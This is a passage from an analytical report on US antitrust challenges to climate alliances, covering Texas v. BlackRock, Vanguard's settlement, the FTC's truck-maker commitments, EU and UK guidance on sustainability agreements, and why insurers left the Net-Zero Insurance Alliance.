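Even then, a plaintiff under the rule of reason would have to show harm to competition in a particular market. At its peak, the insurers' alliance had about 15 per cent of the world's premiums, so a customer its members refused could look for cover elsewhere. But a coal mine needs specialised cover, and the members' share of that market may have been much higher.

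Neither the boycott theory nor the attack on shared targets appears to have reached a court. The theory about shareholders has.

### The coal case

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states had joined by January 2025. The suit concerns nine publicly traded coal producers, including Peabody Energy and Arch Resources. The three asset managers together own between 24.94 and 34.19 per cent of each of seven of these companies, and 10.85 and 8.30 per cent of the other two. BlackRock is the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine.

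The states allege that the managers used these shares to press the companies to halve coal output by 2030, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Trump Administration Supports Attorney General Ken Paxton's Lawsuit Against BlackRock, State Street*. They make three federal antitrust claims:

- The managers agreed to press the coal companies to produce less, in breach of Section 1.
- They also agreed to make the companies disclose their future output, again in breach of Section 1.
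- They used their shares to reduce competition, in breach of Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law.

The states rely on coal prices and output between 2019 and 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5 per cent, while the companies in the suit produced 19.2 per cent less of it. In the South Powder River Basin in Wyoming, the price rose by 21.2 per cent and the companies' output fell by 18.2 per cent, but privately held producers raised their output by 6.1 per cent. This contrast is the states' best evidence, because a higher price should have encouraged all the producers to mine more coal.

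The dates are less helpful to the states. Both sides agree that the pandemic contributed to a sharp fall in coal output in 2020, and the managers calculate that output rose between 2020 and 2022. BlackRock joined Climate Action 100+ in January 2020 and State Street joined in late November. Vanguard never did. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative only in 2021. Much of the fall therefore came before most of the alleged joint pressure. The states answer that output should have returned to its 2019 level once prices soared, and that the managers prevented this. The managers reply that American coal production had been declining for decades.

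Some conservative groups and politicians have also criticised the suit. Dyson reports that it could lead to large sales of shares in American coal companies, which might damage the companies' finances. The states asked the court for divestiture, among other remedies, so if they win, the coal industry could lose some of its largest shareholders.

### The federal agencies take a side

In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported the states in a statement of interest, a brief giving the federal government's view of someone else's case. The agencies accepted that the law protects most index fund investing and ordinary efforts to improve how companies are run. But they said it does not protect investors who use shares in competing companies to encourage output cuts across a market, according to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC file statement of interest over antitrust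 safe harbors* (2025).

The agencies also rejected climate benefits as a defence. In a passage that B2B Local quotes, they argued that airlines could not excuse price fixing by pointing out that they had flown less and emitted less carbon. The comparison is sound on that point, but it assumes that the managers, like airlines that fix prices, made an agreement, which the managers deny.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, used stronger language than the brief. According to the FTC, he accused the companies of blocking coal production in the name of "climate change scaremongering" and said that the agency was carrying out the administration's mission to "protect coal". A firm reading this would have reason to doubt that the agency would give it a sympathetic hearing, whatever the firm thought of the legal argument.

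At a hearing that June, the managers' lawyer Gregg Costa called the antitrust claims "unprecedented", "unsound" and "unsupported" (Bloomberg Law, *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case*, 2025).

### The ruling of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle largely refused to dismiss the suit. He let all three federal antitrust claims and the matching state antitrust claims proceed. He dismissed only three claims, all under Louisiana's and Nebraska's consumer protection laws.

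The managers had argued that Section 7 exempts passive investors. The exemption covers those who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition. Kernodle held that the states had plausibly alleged that the managers used their shares to reduce competition, because the managers had joined climate initiatives, publicly endorsed their goals, and then voted against directors or met the companies' executives. An investor that votes and holds meetings for other reasons keeps the exemption.

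He also drew on a 1957 Supreme Court case, which found that the chemical company du Pont had broken Section 7 with its 23 per cent stake in General Motors. The comparison favours the states, because du Pont held its stake alone, whereas Kernodle exceeded 23 per cent by adding the three managers' holdings together. As far as he knew, no court had yet decided whether investors could break Section 7 by holding overlapping stakes in competing companies.

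The Section 1 claims depended on whether the managers had made an agreement. The states cited the managers' membership of the two climate initiatives as direct evidence that they had. Kernodle disagreed, reasoning that a firm that signs up makes a promise to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. The states conceded that not every signatory belonged to the alleged conspiracy.

That left circumstantial evidence. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day, with State Street a few weeks behind, and all three had then pressed coal companies on climate. Because similar behaviour does not prove an agreement, a plaintiff also needs "plus factors", further facts that make independent action less likely. Kernodle found three:

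- The managers shared a moral motive, the wish to limit climate change.
- They also had a financial one, because they held billions of dollars of coal shares that gained from higher prices.
- All of them pressed the companies to disclose information about future output.

He called the result "a close call", and the first two factors are open to doubt. An investor who worries about the climate has a reason to press coal companies whether or not anyone else does. The financial motive is also doubtful, because higher coal prices help some of an index fund's holdings but hurt others, such as the utilities that buy coal and the factories that buy electricity.

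Kernodle's treatment of membership is also unclear. He wrote that he was not suggesting that either initiative was "the venue of an illegal agreement", yet he described the managers' decisions to join, and the goals they signed up to, as "strong evidence" of a common scheme. The second remark is more worrying for a member's lawyers, because it means that lawful membership can still help to prove an unlawful agreement made elsewhere.

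The states also objected to disclosure, the investors' mildest request. Some of the disclosure requests covered the emissions from customers burning a company's coal. The states argued that a rival could use those figures to work out how much coal the company planned to produce. Kernodle accepted that such an exchange of information could restrain trade.

The judge did refuse to treat the alleged agreement as per se illegal, meaning illegal without proof of harm. The per se rule would have applied if coal producers had agreed to cut their own output. But the states alleged an agreement among investors to press competitors in another industry, and neither side could point to an earlier case like it. Judges apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well. The states must therefore prove harm under the rule of reason, and the managers may dispute it.

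BlackRock called the states' case an "absurd theory", and State Street said there was "no collusion here", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

### What the states have still to prove

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether it describes a plausible violation. Kernodle wrote that the states "may ultimately be unable to prove" either the agreement or the harm. He did not decide what the managers had promised, which year the coal figures should start from, or why output fell.

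In letting the case proceed, one federal judge accepted that the states' legal theory can work, although other district judges need not follow him and an appeals court could overrule him. The ruling also allowed the states to seek the three firms' internal documents and question their staff under oath. That evidence could show that the firms planned their votes together, or that they never discussed coal.

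Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor, told Yahoo Finance that the decision did not prove wrongdoing but was a sign that courts might view joint net-zero efforts as potentially anticompetitive. He saw it as a reason for caution, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case* (2025).

### Vanguard settles and the suit narrows

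Vanguard settled with the states in February 2026. It denied any unlawful act but agreed to pay $29.5 million and accept limits on how it uses its American funds' shares. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* and Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) describe the main terms. Vanguard promised to:

- stop urging any company to take a particular course to reduce its carbon emissions;
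- nominate no directors, submit no shareholder proposals and make no threats to sell its shares in order to influence a company;
- leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, and stay out of any organisation that requires its members to make climate commitments;
- offer investors a say in how their shares are voted, in funds that hold at least half the assets of its US equity funds;
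- give the states documents and witnesses for their case against BlackRock and State Street.

The limits on Vanguard's conduct last five years. In return, the states permanently gave up their claims against the company, under the *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas.

The payment is small for a company that manages $12 trillion, and it is weak evidence of guilt. A news report reposted in Instapundit's *Don't Mess with Texas* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Vanguard wanted to avoid a distraction and tens of millions of dollars in legal fees. The promises matter more because they bar Vanguard for five years from joining a net-zero group that requires climate commitments, even though no judge had ruled that it could not belong to one.

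BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, and in March 2026 they asked Kernodle for judgment on part of it. Federal antitrust law generally allows only direct buyers to claim damages, and households buy coal only indirectly, through the electricity their utilities sell. The managers argued that the chain from their investments to household bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets" (Perera, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, 2026). The states answered that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026).

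Kernodle narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska continue on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2 November 2026). BlackRock and State Street still face claims that could go to trial.

On the other side of the climate debate, Michigan's suit against four oil companies and their trade association failed at a similar point. The state accused them of conspiring since 1979 to suppress renewable energy and keep fuel prices high. Without deciding whether they had conspired, a federal judge dismissed the suit on 22 September 2026 because the link between the alleged conspiracy and what Michigan's consumers paid was too indirect, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*.

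The Justice Department supported the states against the asset managers, and a year later it supported the oil companies' argument about Michigan's right to sue. The two briefs do not contradict each other, because they dealt with different legal questions. Still, a firm deciding whether to stay in a climate alliance would notice which side the department took each time.

### What the truck makers gave up

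The FTC went further against a climate agreement among truck manufacturers, although it too closed the matter without a finding. In July 2023 Daimler Truck, International Motors, PACCAR and Volvo, which together control about 99 per cent of the US heavy truck market, signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California's air regulator. They agreed to follow California's rules on zero-emission sales and engine emissions, with some modifications, even if a court found that the state had no power to impose them.

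In the FTC's view, competitors with nearly the whole market had signed a single agreement that would limit sales of diesel trucks. This is much closer to an ordinary output restriction than anything the financial alliances signed, because the manufacturers sell the trucks themselves. Nebraska had already sued the manufacturers over the partnership in November 2024.

Firms can normally defend themselves if they restrict competition under a clear state policy that officials supervise. They may also lobby a government together. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) gives three reasons why these protections might not apply:

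- A truck maker might try to enforce the agreement against its competitors.
- The companies had promised to obey the rules even without a valid state law behind them.
- California's voters and legislators had no obvious way to change the terms.

The second reason became urgent in June 2025, when President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled the federal permissions California needed for its truck rules. If the promise still stood after that, it rested only on a private agreement.

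The truck makers gave the FTC written commitments. They accepted that the partnership was unenforceable and promised never to enforce it against one another and to sell trucks without regard to its limits. They also promised never to make another agreement with a US state that fixed output or emissions and let competitors enforce it, or one that would still apply if the state lost its legal authority. Their trade association made similar promises. The published terms included no fine. Daimler Truck North America offered its commitments to "address the FTC's concerns" (*Daimler Truck Letter of Commitment*, 2025).

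The FTC closed its investigation on 12 August 2025, 11 days after the coal ruling. It warned that the closure should not be taken to mean that no violation had occurred, and it kept the right to act again. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the truck makers' commitments the agency's second win that month against "ESG collusion", after the coal ruling. He was right that US antitrust law has no exemption for environmental goals, but neither win established collusion. The truck makers gave up their agreement before a court could test the FTC's theory, and the asset managers had only lost a preliminary motion.

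### How an unproven claim moves a firm's lawyers

A company's lawyers may recommend leaving an alliance even if they think it is legal. Suppose a bank's lawyers put the chance of losing an antitrust case at 2 per cent, and customers could prove losses of $1 billion. The court would triple the damages to $3 billion, and the bank could have to pay all of it if the other members did not. In that case, its expected loss would be $60 million. It would also have to pay its own lawyers, probably for several years, even if it won.

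These figures are invented, but they show why even a weak claim can be expensive. The bank would weigh that expense against the value of membership. Since it could keep its climate targets after leaving, it might lose little except its standing with some clients and campaigners.

A lawsuit also forces firms to hand over documents. A plaintiff could use an employee's message to a rival about coal clients to argue that the two firms had an understanding, even if the employee meant nothing improper. Lawyers can reduce this risk with agendas, minutes and rules about what members may discuss, but a firm that leaves the alliance avoids the meetings altogether.

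The legal risk is also hard to settle because so many authorities can raise it. According to Kelley Drye, several states have investigated financial firms' joint climate commitments and passed laws limiting public contracts with firms that they accuse of discriminating against certain industries. An attorney general can send a threatening letter and never sue, which leaves the firm no chance to win in court. When the coal suit did produce a ruling, lawyers had to interpret it for clients who were not defendants. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb published *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) five days after the ruling.

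A firm that leaves an alliance limits its exposure to what the remaining members do later, but it can still be liable for what happened before it left. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in late 2022, and the states still sued it two years later.

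## What did EU and UK competition authorities allow?

In 2023, the year most of the insurers left their alliance, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on how competitors may cooperate on climate goals. Both allowed more cooperation than US law does. The CMA listed an agreement not to insure fossil fuel producers among those it might permit. That same year, 23 American attorneys general called similar conduct a possible boycott. But neither authority could protect a firm from a lawsuit in the United States.

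### The Commission's sustainability chapter

The Commission adopted its new guidelines on cooperation between competitors on 1 June 2023, and they took effect a month later. Little, Berg and colleagues (2023) note in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that the 2001 guidelines had a chapter on environmental agreements, but the 2010 version did not mention sustainability agreements. The new chapter on sustainability agreements covers far more than climate. The Commission based its definition of a sustainability objective on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to its press release, which IEU Monitoring reprinted.

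Some agreements fall outside Article 101 because they do not affect how firms compete. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) gives three examples. Firms may agree on their internal conduct, such as cutting waste in their own offices. They may build a shared database on suppliers' environmental records, provided no firm has to buy from or avoid particular suppliers. They may also run a joint campaign to raise public awareness.

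Competitors may also agree to obey precise rules in a binding international treaty when a government has failed to enforce those rules. This would not help a bank much with the Paris Agreement, which sets goals for governments but no precise rules that a company could obey.

The Commission was more generous to sustainability standards, meaning common rules that participating firms promise to meet, for example on recycled material in packaging. It gave them a "soft safe harbour", so that a standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets six conditions. Mondaq's *Latest developments in EU antitrust and ESG* sets them out:

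1. Any interested firm can take part in developing the standard, through an open and transparent process.
2. Firms that stay out have no obligations under it.
3. Participants remain free to apply higher standards.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Other firms can adopt the standard later, on fair terms.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants together have no more than 20 per cent of any affected market.

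The Commission relaxed the last condition during drafting. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the earlier version did not allow a standard to raise prices significantly, however small its participants were. The safe harbour is "soft" because a standard that misses a condition may still be legal. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission gives green light to certain types of sustainability agreements*, the Commission would then examine the standard's actual effects, taking into account the participants' market power and how much of the market they cover.

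The Commission also let participants bind themselves to a standard as a minimum, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls a "step change". The Commission is more likely to accept that a standard's purpose is genuine if firms have a system to monitor and enforce it, whereas in the United States that system would help a plaintiff.

It is unclear whether the alliances would have qualified. They resembled standards in that they published their rules, admitted new members and let each member aim higher. But the banks' alliance was large enough that it could easily have exceeded the 20 per cent limit in some national markets. Its members would then have needed to show that their targets did not significantly raise the cost of credit or worsen its terms. That would have been hard to show for lending to coal companies, which a bank might drop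 to meet its target.

### Whose benefits count

An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal in the EU if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). The hardest condition for a climate agreement to meet is that consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, because the buyers in one market pay the higher price while lower emissions help everyone.

The Commission counts benefits to wider society only if the buyers belong to the group that benefits, or largely overlap with it. Only the buyers' own share of the benefit can make up for their loss. In one example from its guidelines, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. In another, Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton mostly live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fewer chemicals, so that benefit is unlikely to count.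 But if the firms can prove that buyers value the farmers' gain enough to pay more for the clothes, the Commission accepts that as a benefit to the buyers.

Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit. Others found the Commission too cautious. *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU in the Assessment of Sustainability* (Bellis, 2023) argues that it relied too heavily on the exemption, and reports that some companies thought the guidelines discouraged cooperation. The complaint has some force because firms that rely on the exemption must prove they meet all four conditions, often by estimating benefits that will arrive decades later.

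In its *Green Agreements Guidance* of 12 October 2023, the CMA said it would instead count the benefits of climate agreements to all UK consumers, whether or not they bought the product. As an invented example, suppose that British boiler makers agree to stop selling their most polluting models. Buyers pay £50 million a year more, and the lower emissions are worth £80 million a year to the UK population, including £5 million to the buyers. Under the Commission's approach, the agreement would fail this condition because the buyers' £5 million benefit does not make up for the £50 million they pay. Under the CMA's approach, the full £80 million would count, so the agreement would meet the condition by £30 million, though it would still have to meet the other three. A large gap between the benefits to buyers and to the whole population is typical of climate agreements, because their benefits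 are spread widely.

The CMA justified the exception by citing the size of the threat, the degree of public concern and the UK's binding emissions commitments. It also gave an economic reason in its *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023). A firm that switches to a cleaner but more expensive input may lose business to rivals that do not, so no firm switches unless they all do. Cooperation can overcome this "first-mover disadvantage". The argument is strongest when firms would have acted if not for their rivals, but the guidance still requires them to show that nothing less restrictive would have worked as well.

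To qualify for the exception, firms must show that their agreement meets or exceeds legal requirements or well-established climate targets, and only benefits to UK consumers count. Dolmans, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*, question the restriction to UK consumers because climate change is a worldwide problem. The CMA softened this restriction by presuming that emission cuts abroad also benefit people in the UK. It tightened the fourth condition, requiring "meaningful" competition to remain rather than only "some", as in its draft. An industry-wide agreement would meet this condition more easily if firms still competed on price and quality.

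### The Dutch approach

The CMA took its approach to benefits from the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), according to Dolmans and colleagues. In its 2021 second draft of the *Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, the ACM proposed to count benefits to the whole of society for any agreement that reduced environmental damage, not just climate agreements. After the Commission adopted its guidelines, the ACM said it would align its guidance with them, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*.

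Under its October 2023 policy rule, the ACM would still normally leave an environmental agreement alone if the benefits clearly outweighed the harm and consumers received an appreciable part of those benefits. The rule covers only which cases the ACM pursues, so it does not change what EU law prohibits.

Even the Dutch authority, the ACM, has refused to support a climate agreement. In 2013 power companies planned to close five old coal plants early as part of a national energy accord, but the ACM calculated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth to them. The washing machine makers had an easier case in 1999, because their own customers recovered the cost through lower electricity bills.

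### What the CMA told financial firms

The Commission's chapter gives no example about lending, insurance or joint pressure by investors. The CMA addressed all three.

Its February 2023 draft listed an agreement "not to provide support such as financing or insurance to fossil fuel producers" as an example of a climate agreement. According to Freeths' *Green Agreements* (2023), the final text gave seven examples, including an agreement not to finance or insure fossil fuel projects. This is narrower, since an insurer could turn down a new oil field and still insure the company that wanted to drill it.

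Being on the list made such a refusal eligible for the CMA's broader assessment of benefits, but did not make it legal. Travers Smith's *UK CMA Green Agreements Guidance* explains that the CMA was unlikely to treat a collective refusal as a restriction by object, the category that includes cartels. Firms would still need to assess its effects on competition. A group of banks that refused to finance any new coal mine would have to ask whether other lenders could replace them and, if not, whether the agreement qualified for an exemption, which US law does not offer.

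The summary of the CMA's final *Green agreements guidance* lists non-binding industry-wide targets among the agreements that are unlikely to raise concerns, along with agreements that help firms monitor and report on their own targets. Much of what the banks' and insurers' alliances did fits this description. However, their targets may not count as non-binding, because both alliances set deadlines and the banks' alliance could remove a member that repeatedly fell short.

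The CMA added examples for investors only in the final text, after some investors had asked during the consultation how competition law applied to joint stewardship. The Investment Association, which represents British investment managers, named GFANZ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in its response. The CMA then said that shareholders in the same company were unlikely to break competition law by agreeing to vote for environmental policies. The law firm Travers Smith linked this passage to the US allegations against Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative.

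The British guidance also lets shareholders in *competing* companies act together. According to Freshfields, the policies they press for must encourage only the kinds of agreement between those companies that the CMA already considers unlikely to restrict competition. Investors could therefore ask several coal companies to adopt a common method of reporting emissions. They could not rely on this part of the guidance if they asked all of them to halve their output, which is what Texas and the other states accuse BlackRock and State Street of doing.

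Mayer Brown (2024) counts eight categories of low-risk agreement across the guidance, and similarly warns that the conditions attached to them may make them less clear-cut than they seem.

The CMA encouraged coordination on climate. It wrote in its draft that industry collaboration was "likely to be necessary" for the UK to meet its commitments, and it did not want fear of competition law to deter firms from lawful projects. The Commission was more reserved and mainly wanted to make clear that its rules did not prevent such collaboration. Neither authority asked any firm to join an alliance, and both left firms to judge for themselves whether their agreements were legal.

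### Asking in advance

Firms, trade associations and charities that were unsure about an agreement could ask the CMA for informal guidance under what it called an open-door policy. The parties first had to submit their own assessment of the agreement. The CMA would then carry out a light review, proportionate to the agreement's size and likely effect. In a regulated industry such as banking, it would also consult the regulator.

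The CMA promised firms that used its open-door policy that, if it later changed its mind and found that their agreement broke the law, it would not fine them or seek to disqualify their directors, provided that they had not withheld important information. They also had to follow its recommendations and keep the agreement under review. Firms that did not consult the CMA could also expect no enforcement action if their agreements clearly followed the principles in the guidance.

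In one case, WWF-UK, the British branch of the conservation charity, asked the CMA about a proposed joint commitment by leading supermarkets. They would increase the number of their suppliers with net-zero targets by an agreed date, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Publishes Informal Guidance On WWF-UK Climate Change Agreement* (2024). The supermarkets compete for both shoppers and suppliers, so a joint demand on suppliers could in principle restrict competition. The CMA cleared the plan in guidance published on 19 March 2024.

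The supermarkets' plan was similar to one option in the insurers' protocol, which the attorneys general had attacked. Under that option, insurers would get clients to set science-based targets. The comparison is not exact, because the supermarkets were dealing with suppliers and the insurers with customers, who might have been unable to operate without cover. Still, it suggests that the insurers would have had a reasonable chance of a favourable answer from the UK competition authority.

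The insurers had approached the CMA early. In November 2021, four months after its launch, the alliance answered a CMA consultation. Net-Zero Insurance Alliance's *Response to CMA call for inputs on environmental sustainability* (2021) describes a "very conservative approach" to drafting its commitments, because members had to comply with competition rules in several countries at once and were unsure how authorities would apply them. It asked the CMA to consider three changes:

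- placing climate agreements outside the Chapter I prohibition if they had a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary;
- presuming that sustainability agreements were beneficial, unless the CMA or someone else proved otherwise;
- granting a formal exemption, like those the government gave during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The alliance also wanted the CMA to count benefits to society as a whole, and said it would welcome direct talks "at an appropriate time". Two years later the CMA largely agreed about the benefits, though it kept climate agreements subject to competition law. By then the alliance had lost most of its members. Neither it nor the other three groups appear to have received formal clearance.

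The Commission also offered informal guidance and, according to Conventus Law, encouraged firms to ask for it. But a year after the guidelines appeared, the Commission was receiving few, if any, requests about particular projects, Boyce (2024) reports in *EU-US antitrust culture clash pushes global businesses to shun climate collaboration*, written for the news service MLex.

One reason was that many projects were local and went to national authorities. Boyce lists several that the ACM approved, including a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to store carbon dioxide in old gas fields and one by soft-drink suppliers to stop putting plastic handles on multipacks. The German authority accepted reusable trays for potted plants. Most of these agreements were far smaller than a pledge to change how the world's largest banks lend.

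The Commission issued its own sustainability opinion in July 2025, as informal guidance to port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together. The opinion applied the 2023 guidelines without changing them. British policy was also stable. The CMA's publication page for *Environmental sustainability agreements* (2023) listed no update to the guidance as of March 2026.

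### The car makers who agreed not to do better

The Commission had already shown that it would punish a cartel even when the agreement concerned an environmental matter. On 8 July 2021 it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875,189,000, for an agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel, according to the Commission's press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

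The companies' engineers met regularly between June 2009 and October 2014 to discuss nitrogen oxides, a harmful part of diesel fumes. Cars can remove them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills, so a manufacturer could compete by fitting a bigger tank and cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly. Instead, the companies agreed on tank sizes and exchanged sensitive information. This assured each company that the others would not clean beyond the legal requirement, although they had the technology to do so (JURIST, *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen*, 2021).

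The companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers, but their agreement was still illegal, whether or not their cars broke emissions law. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, so it reduced all the fines by 20 per cent (see also Kramer Levin, *Car emissions case*).

The Commission told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck and develop dosing software together. These projects made the technology easier to use, whereas the deal on tank sizes, which the Commission objected to, removed a reason to improve it.

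Under the third condition of the 2023 safe harbour, participants must likewise remain free to exceed the standard. The CMA regards limits on innovation, or on developing greener products, as very likely to be unlawful. A climate agreement is therefore much less legally risky if it sets a minimum standard for its members than if it sets a maximum.

### Why permission did not keep members in

The guidance came too late for the insurers. Munich Re left on 31 March 2023, when the CMA had published only a draft, and the main wave of departures was over before the Commission adopted its guidelines on 1 June. Late guidance cannot explain the banks' departures, because the CMA's final guidance had been in force for nearly two years when HSBC and Barclays left their alliance in the summer of 2025.

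A competition authority can only promise not to use its own powers, so the CMA's guidance does not bind the European Commission or an American attorney general. Companies are not fully protected in the UK either, because a customer who claims to have lost money can still sue. The CMA said it might intervene in such a case if it had approved the agreement. That could help the defendants, but the judge would decide the case.

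A firm that asks the CMA for permission also creates evidence, because it has to describe the agreement in writing and assess how it might restrict competition. An American plaintiff could seek that document and search it for admissions. A bank's US lawyers might therefore advise against asking, even if its London lawyers were certain the request would succeed.

Before it left the insurers' alliance, Lloyd's told the CMA that the lack of international agreement on competition enforcement was a "key challenge" for a market that serves customers in more than 200 territories. Its response to the CMA's draft welcomed the more flexible British approach and urged the CMA to use its influence to win similar flexibility abroad. The law firm Linklaters also asked the CMA to work with other regulators, since multinational companies' net-zero projects are often global.

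The American agencies were not receptive, even before Trump returned to office. Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair, said in April 2024 that there was "no ESG exemption to the antitrust laws" and that firms wanting one should ask Congress. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had published guidelines on sustainability agreements by July 2024, when Boyce was writing.

Boyce attributes the lack of large cross-border projects mainly to this uncertainty. He argues that EU approval was of little use to a company that might still face subpoenas in the United States, and that fear of politically driven investigations had stopped other joint projects before they started. He does not name those projects, so it is hard to check whether they failed for that reason. But Lloyd's and the insurers' alliance had described the same concern to the CMA, and the alliance had raised it before the American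 attorneys general sent their letter.

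## How much of the collapse did antitrust threats cause?

Antitrust threats very probably explain why the insurers' alliance collapsed when it did. They mattered less to the big American banks, which stayed in their alliance through two years of investigations and left only after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In the two investor groups, the importance of antitrust varied by firm.

Few firms said why they left, and the reasons they gave are weak evidence. A firm that feared an antitrust case may not have said so, because admitting it would suggest the firm was vulnerable to one. Legal risk may also have been an excuse for firms that had lost interest in climate policy. The timing of the exits and the differences between the firms that left and those that stayed are better evidence.

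### The rival explanations

Five other things could have driven members out:

- Some states passed laws against firms that boycott fossil fuel companies.
- Trump's election changed what firms expected from the federal government.
- The alliances asked more of their members over time.
- Oil, gas and coal stayed profitable, so cutting ties with them was expensive.
- Many members may never have been strongly committed.

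Levy and Kaplan (2025), in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, favour the last two. They interviewed more than 80 executives from financial institutions, activist organisations and oil and gas companies. Many financial firms had joined because of pressure from peers, investors, regulators and even executives' own families, not because they feared losing money to climate change. Membership later became a liability because campaigners accused members of hypocrisy for still lending to oil companies. European banks that sharply cut such lending lost the business to other lenders.

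This account explains why firms gave up membership so easily, but it doesn't fit the dates well. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet the banks' alliance kept growing until 2024. Fossil fuel profits gave banks an ongoing reason to leave, but something else must have determined when they left.

State laws raise a similar difficulty. In 2021 Texas passed a law that required companies seeking most public contracts worth $100,000 or more to confirm in writing that they did not boycott energy companies. It also required state pension funds to sell their shares in financial firms that boycotted energy companies. Oklahoma, Kentucky and West Virginia passed their own versions in 2022. The consulting firm Pleiades Strategy counted more than 300 bills against ESG investing introduced by state legislators between 2021 and early 2024 (cited in Rives, 2024), though many bills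 never become law.

A bank's own lending policy can break an anti-boycott law even if the bank has no agreement with a rival, so leaving an alliance removes only part of the legal risk. In January 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, mentioned the American banks' departures when he threatened them over their ESG commitments, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. If he objected to each bank's own policies, Section 1 would not apply, but a boycott law might. But these laws were already in force in 2022, and the largest American banks stayed in the alliance for another two years.

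### Why the insurers left within weeks

The insurers' alliance lost 12 of its 28 members within 17 days of the letter from the attorneys general. Republican attorneys general had also sent threats and requests for information to the banks' and asset managers' alliances, but neither had lost many members by then. This is the most useful comparison in the episode because much the same accusers made much the same accusation against all three alliances, with different results.

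Wilkes (2023), reporting for Reuters, attributed the difference to regulation. Two people in the insurance industry and a former regulator told him that states are the main regulators of insurers, whereas major banks and asset managers answer mostly to federal agencies. An insurer needs a licence in each state where it sells, and many states must also approve its prices. A hostile state can therefore put pressure on an insurer without proving an antitrust violation.

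The former regulator was Dave Jones, once California's insurance commissioner. He thought the attorneys general had taken advantage of the states' power over insurers, but he did not believe their antitrust accusations had merit. Curtis Ravenel, an adviser to GFANZ, added that insurers were less used to political pressure than banks.

Three sources are limited evidence for this explanation, and attorneys general usually don't regulate insurance. The insurers' alliance also differed from the others in ways unrelated to regulation. Its members had to announce their first targets by July 2023, which gave firms with doubts a reason to decide that spring. It was also much smaller than the banks' alliance, so each exit was more conspicuous. Still, the regulatory explanation fits the facts well, and the letter supports it, because the attorneys general accused the insurers of breaking state insurance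 law as well as antitrust law.

If American threats drove the exits, the firms with the most US exposure should have left first, and they mostly did. A firm's US exposure is what it stands to lose in the United States through its sales, assets, licences or public contracts. AXA, Mapfre, Tokio Marine and Sompo all had sizeable American businesses, and Rives and Barrett (2023) found that many of the European companies that left earned a significant share of their premiums in the United States. Achmea, a Dutch cooperative, was among the insurers that planned to stay.

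But by the end of May, firms with very little American business were leaving too. People familiar with the remaining members' discussions told Wilkes that these exits had unnerved those members, as had the departure of insurers whose own lawyers had assured them that they were not violating US antitrust law.

The strength of the legal case cannot explain this second wave. Each exit reduced the alliance's share of the insurance market, which weakened the boycott theory against the remaining members. If insurers had cared only about whether they would win in court, departures should have slowed. Instead they sped up, probably because a shrinking alliance offered less prestige and made each remaining member easier to single out.

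### Firms that left one alliance and stayed in another

Some firms belonged to two alliances and left only one. Their choices are informative because each firm had the same size, lawyers and US exposure in both alliances.

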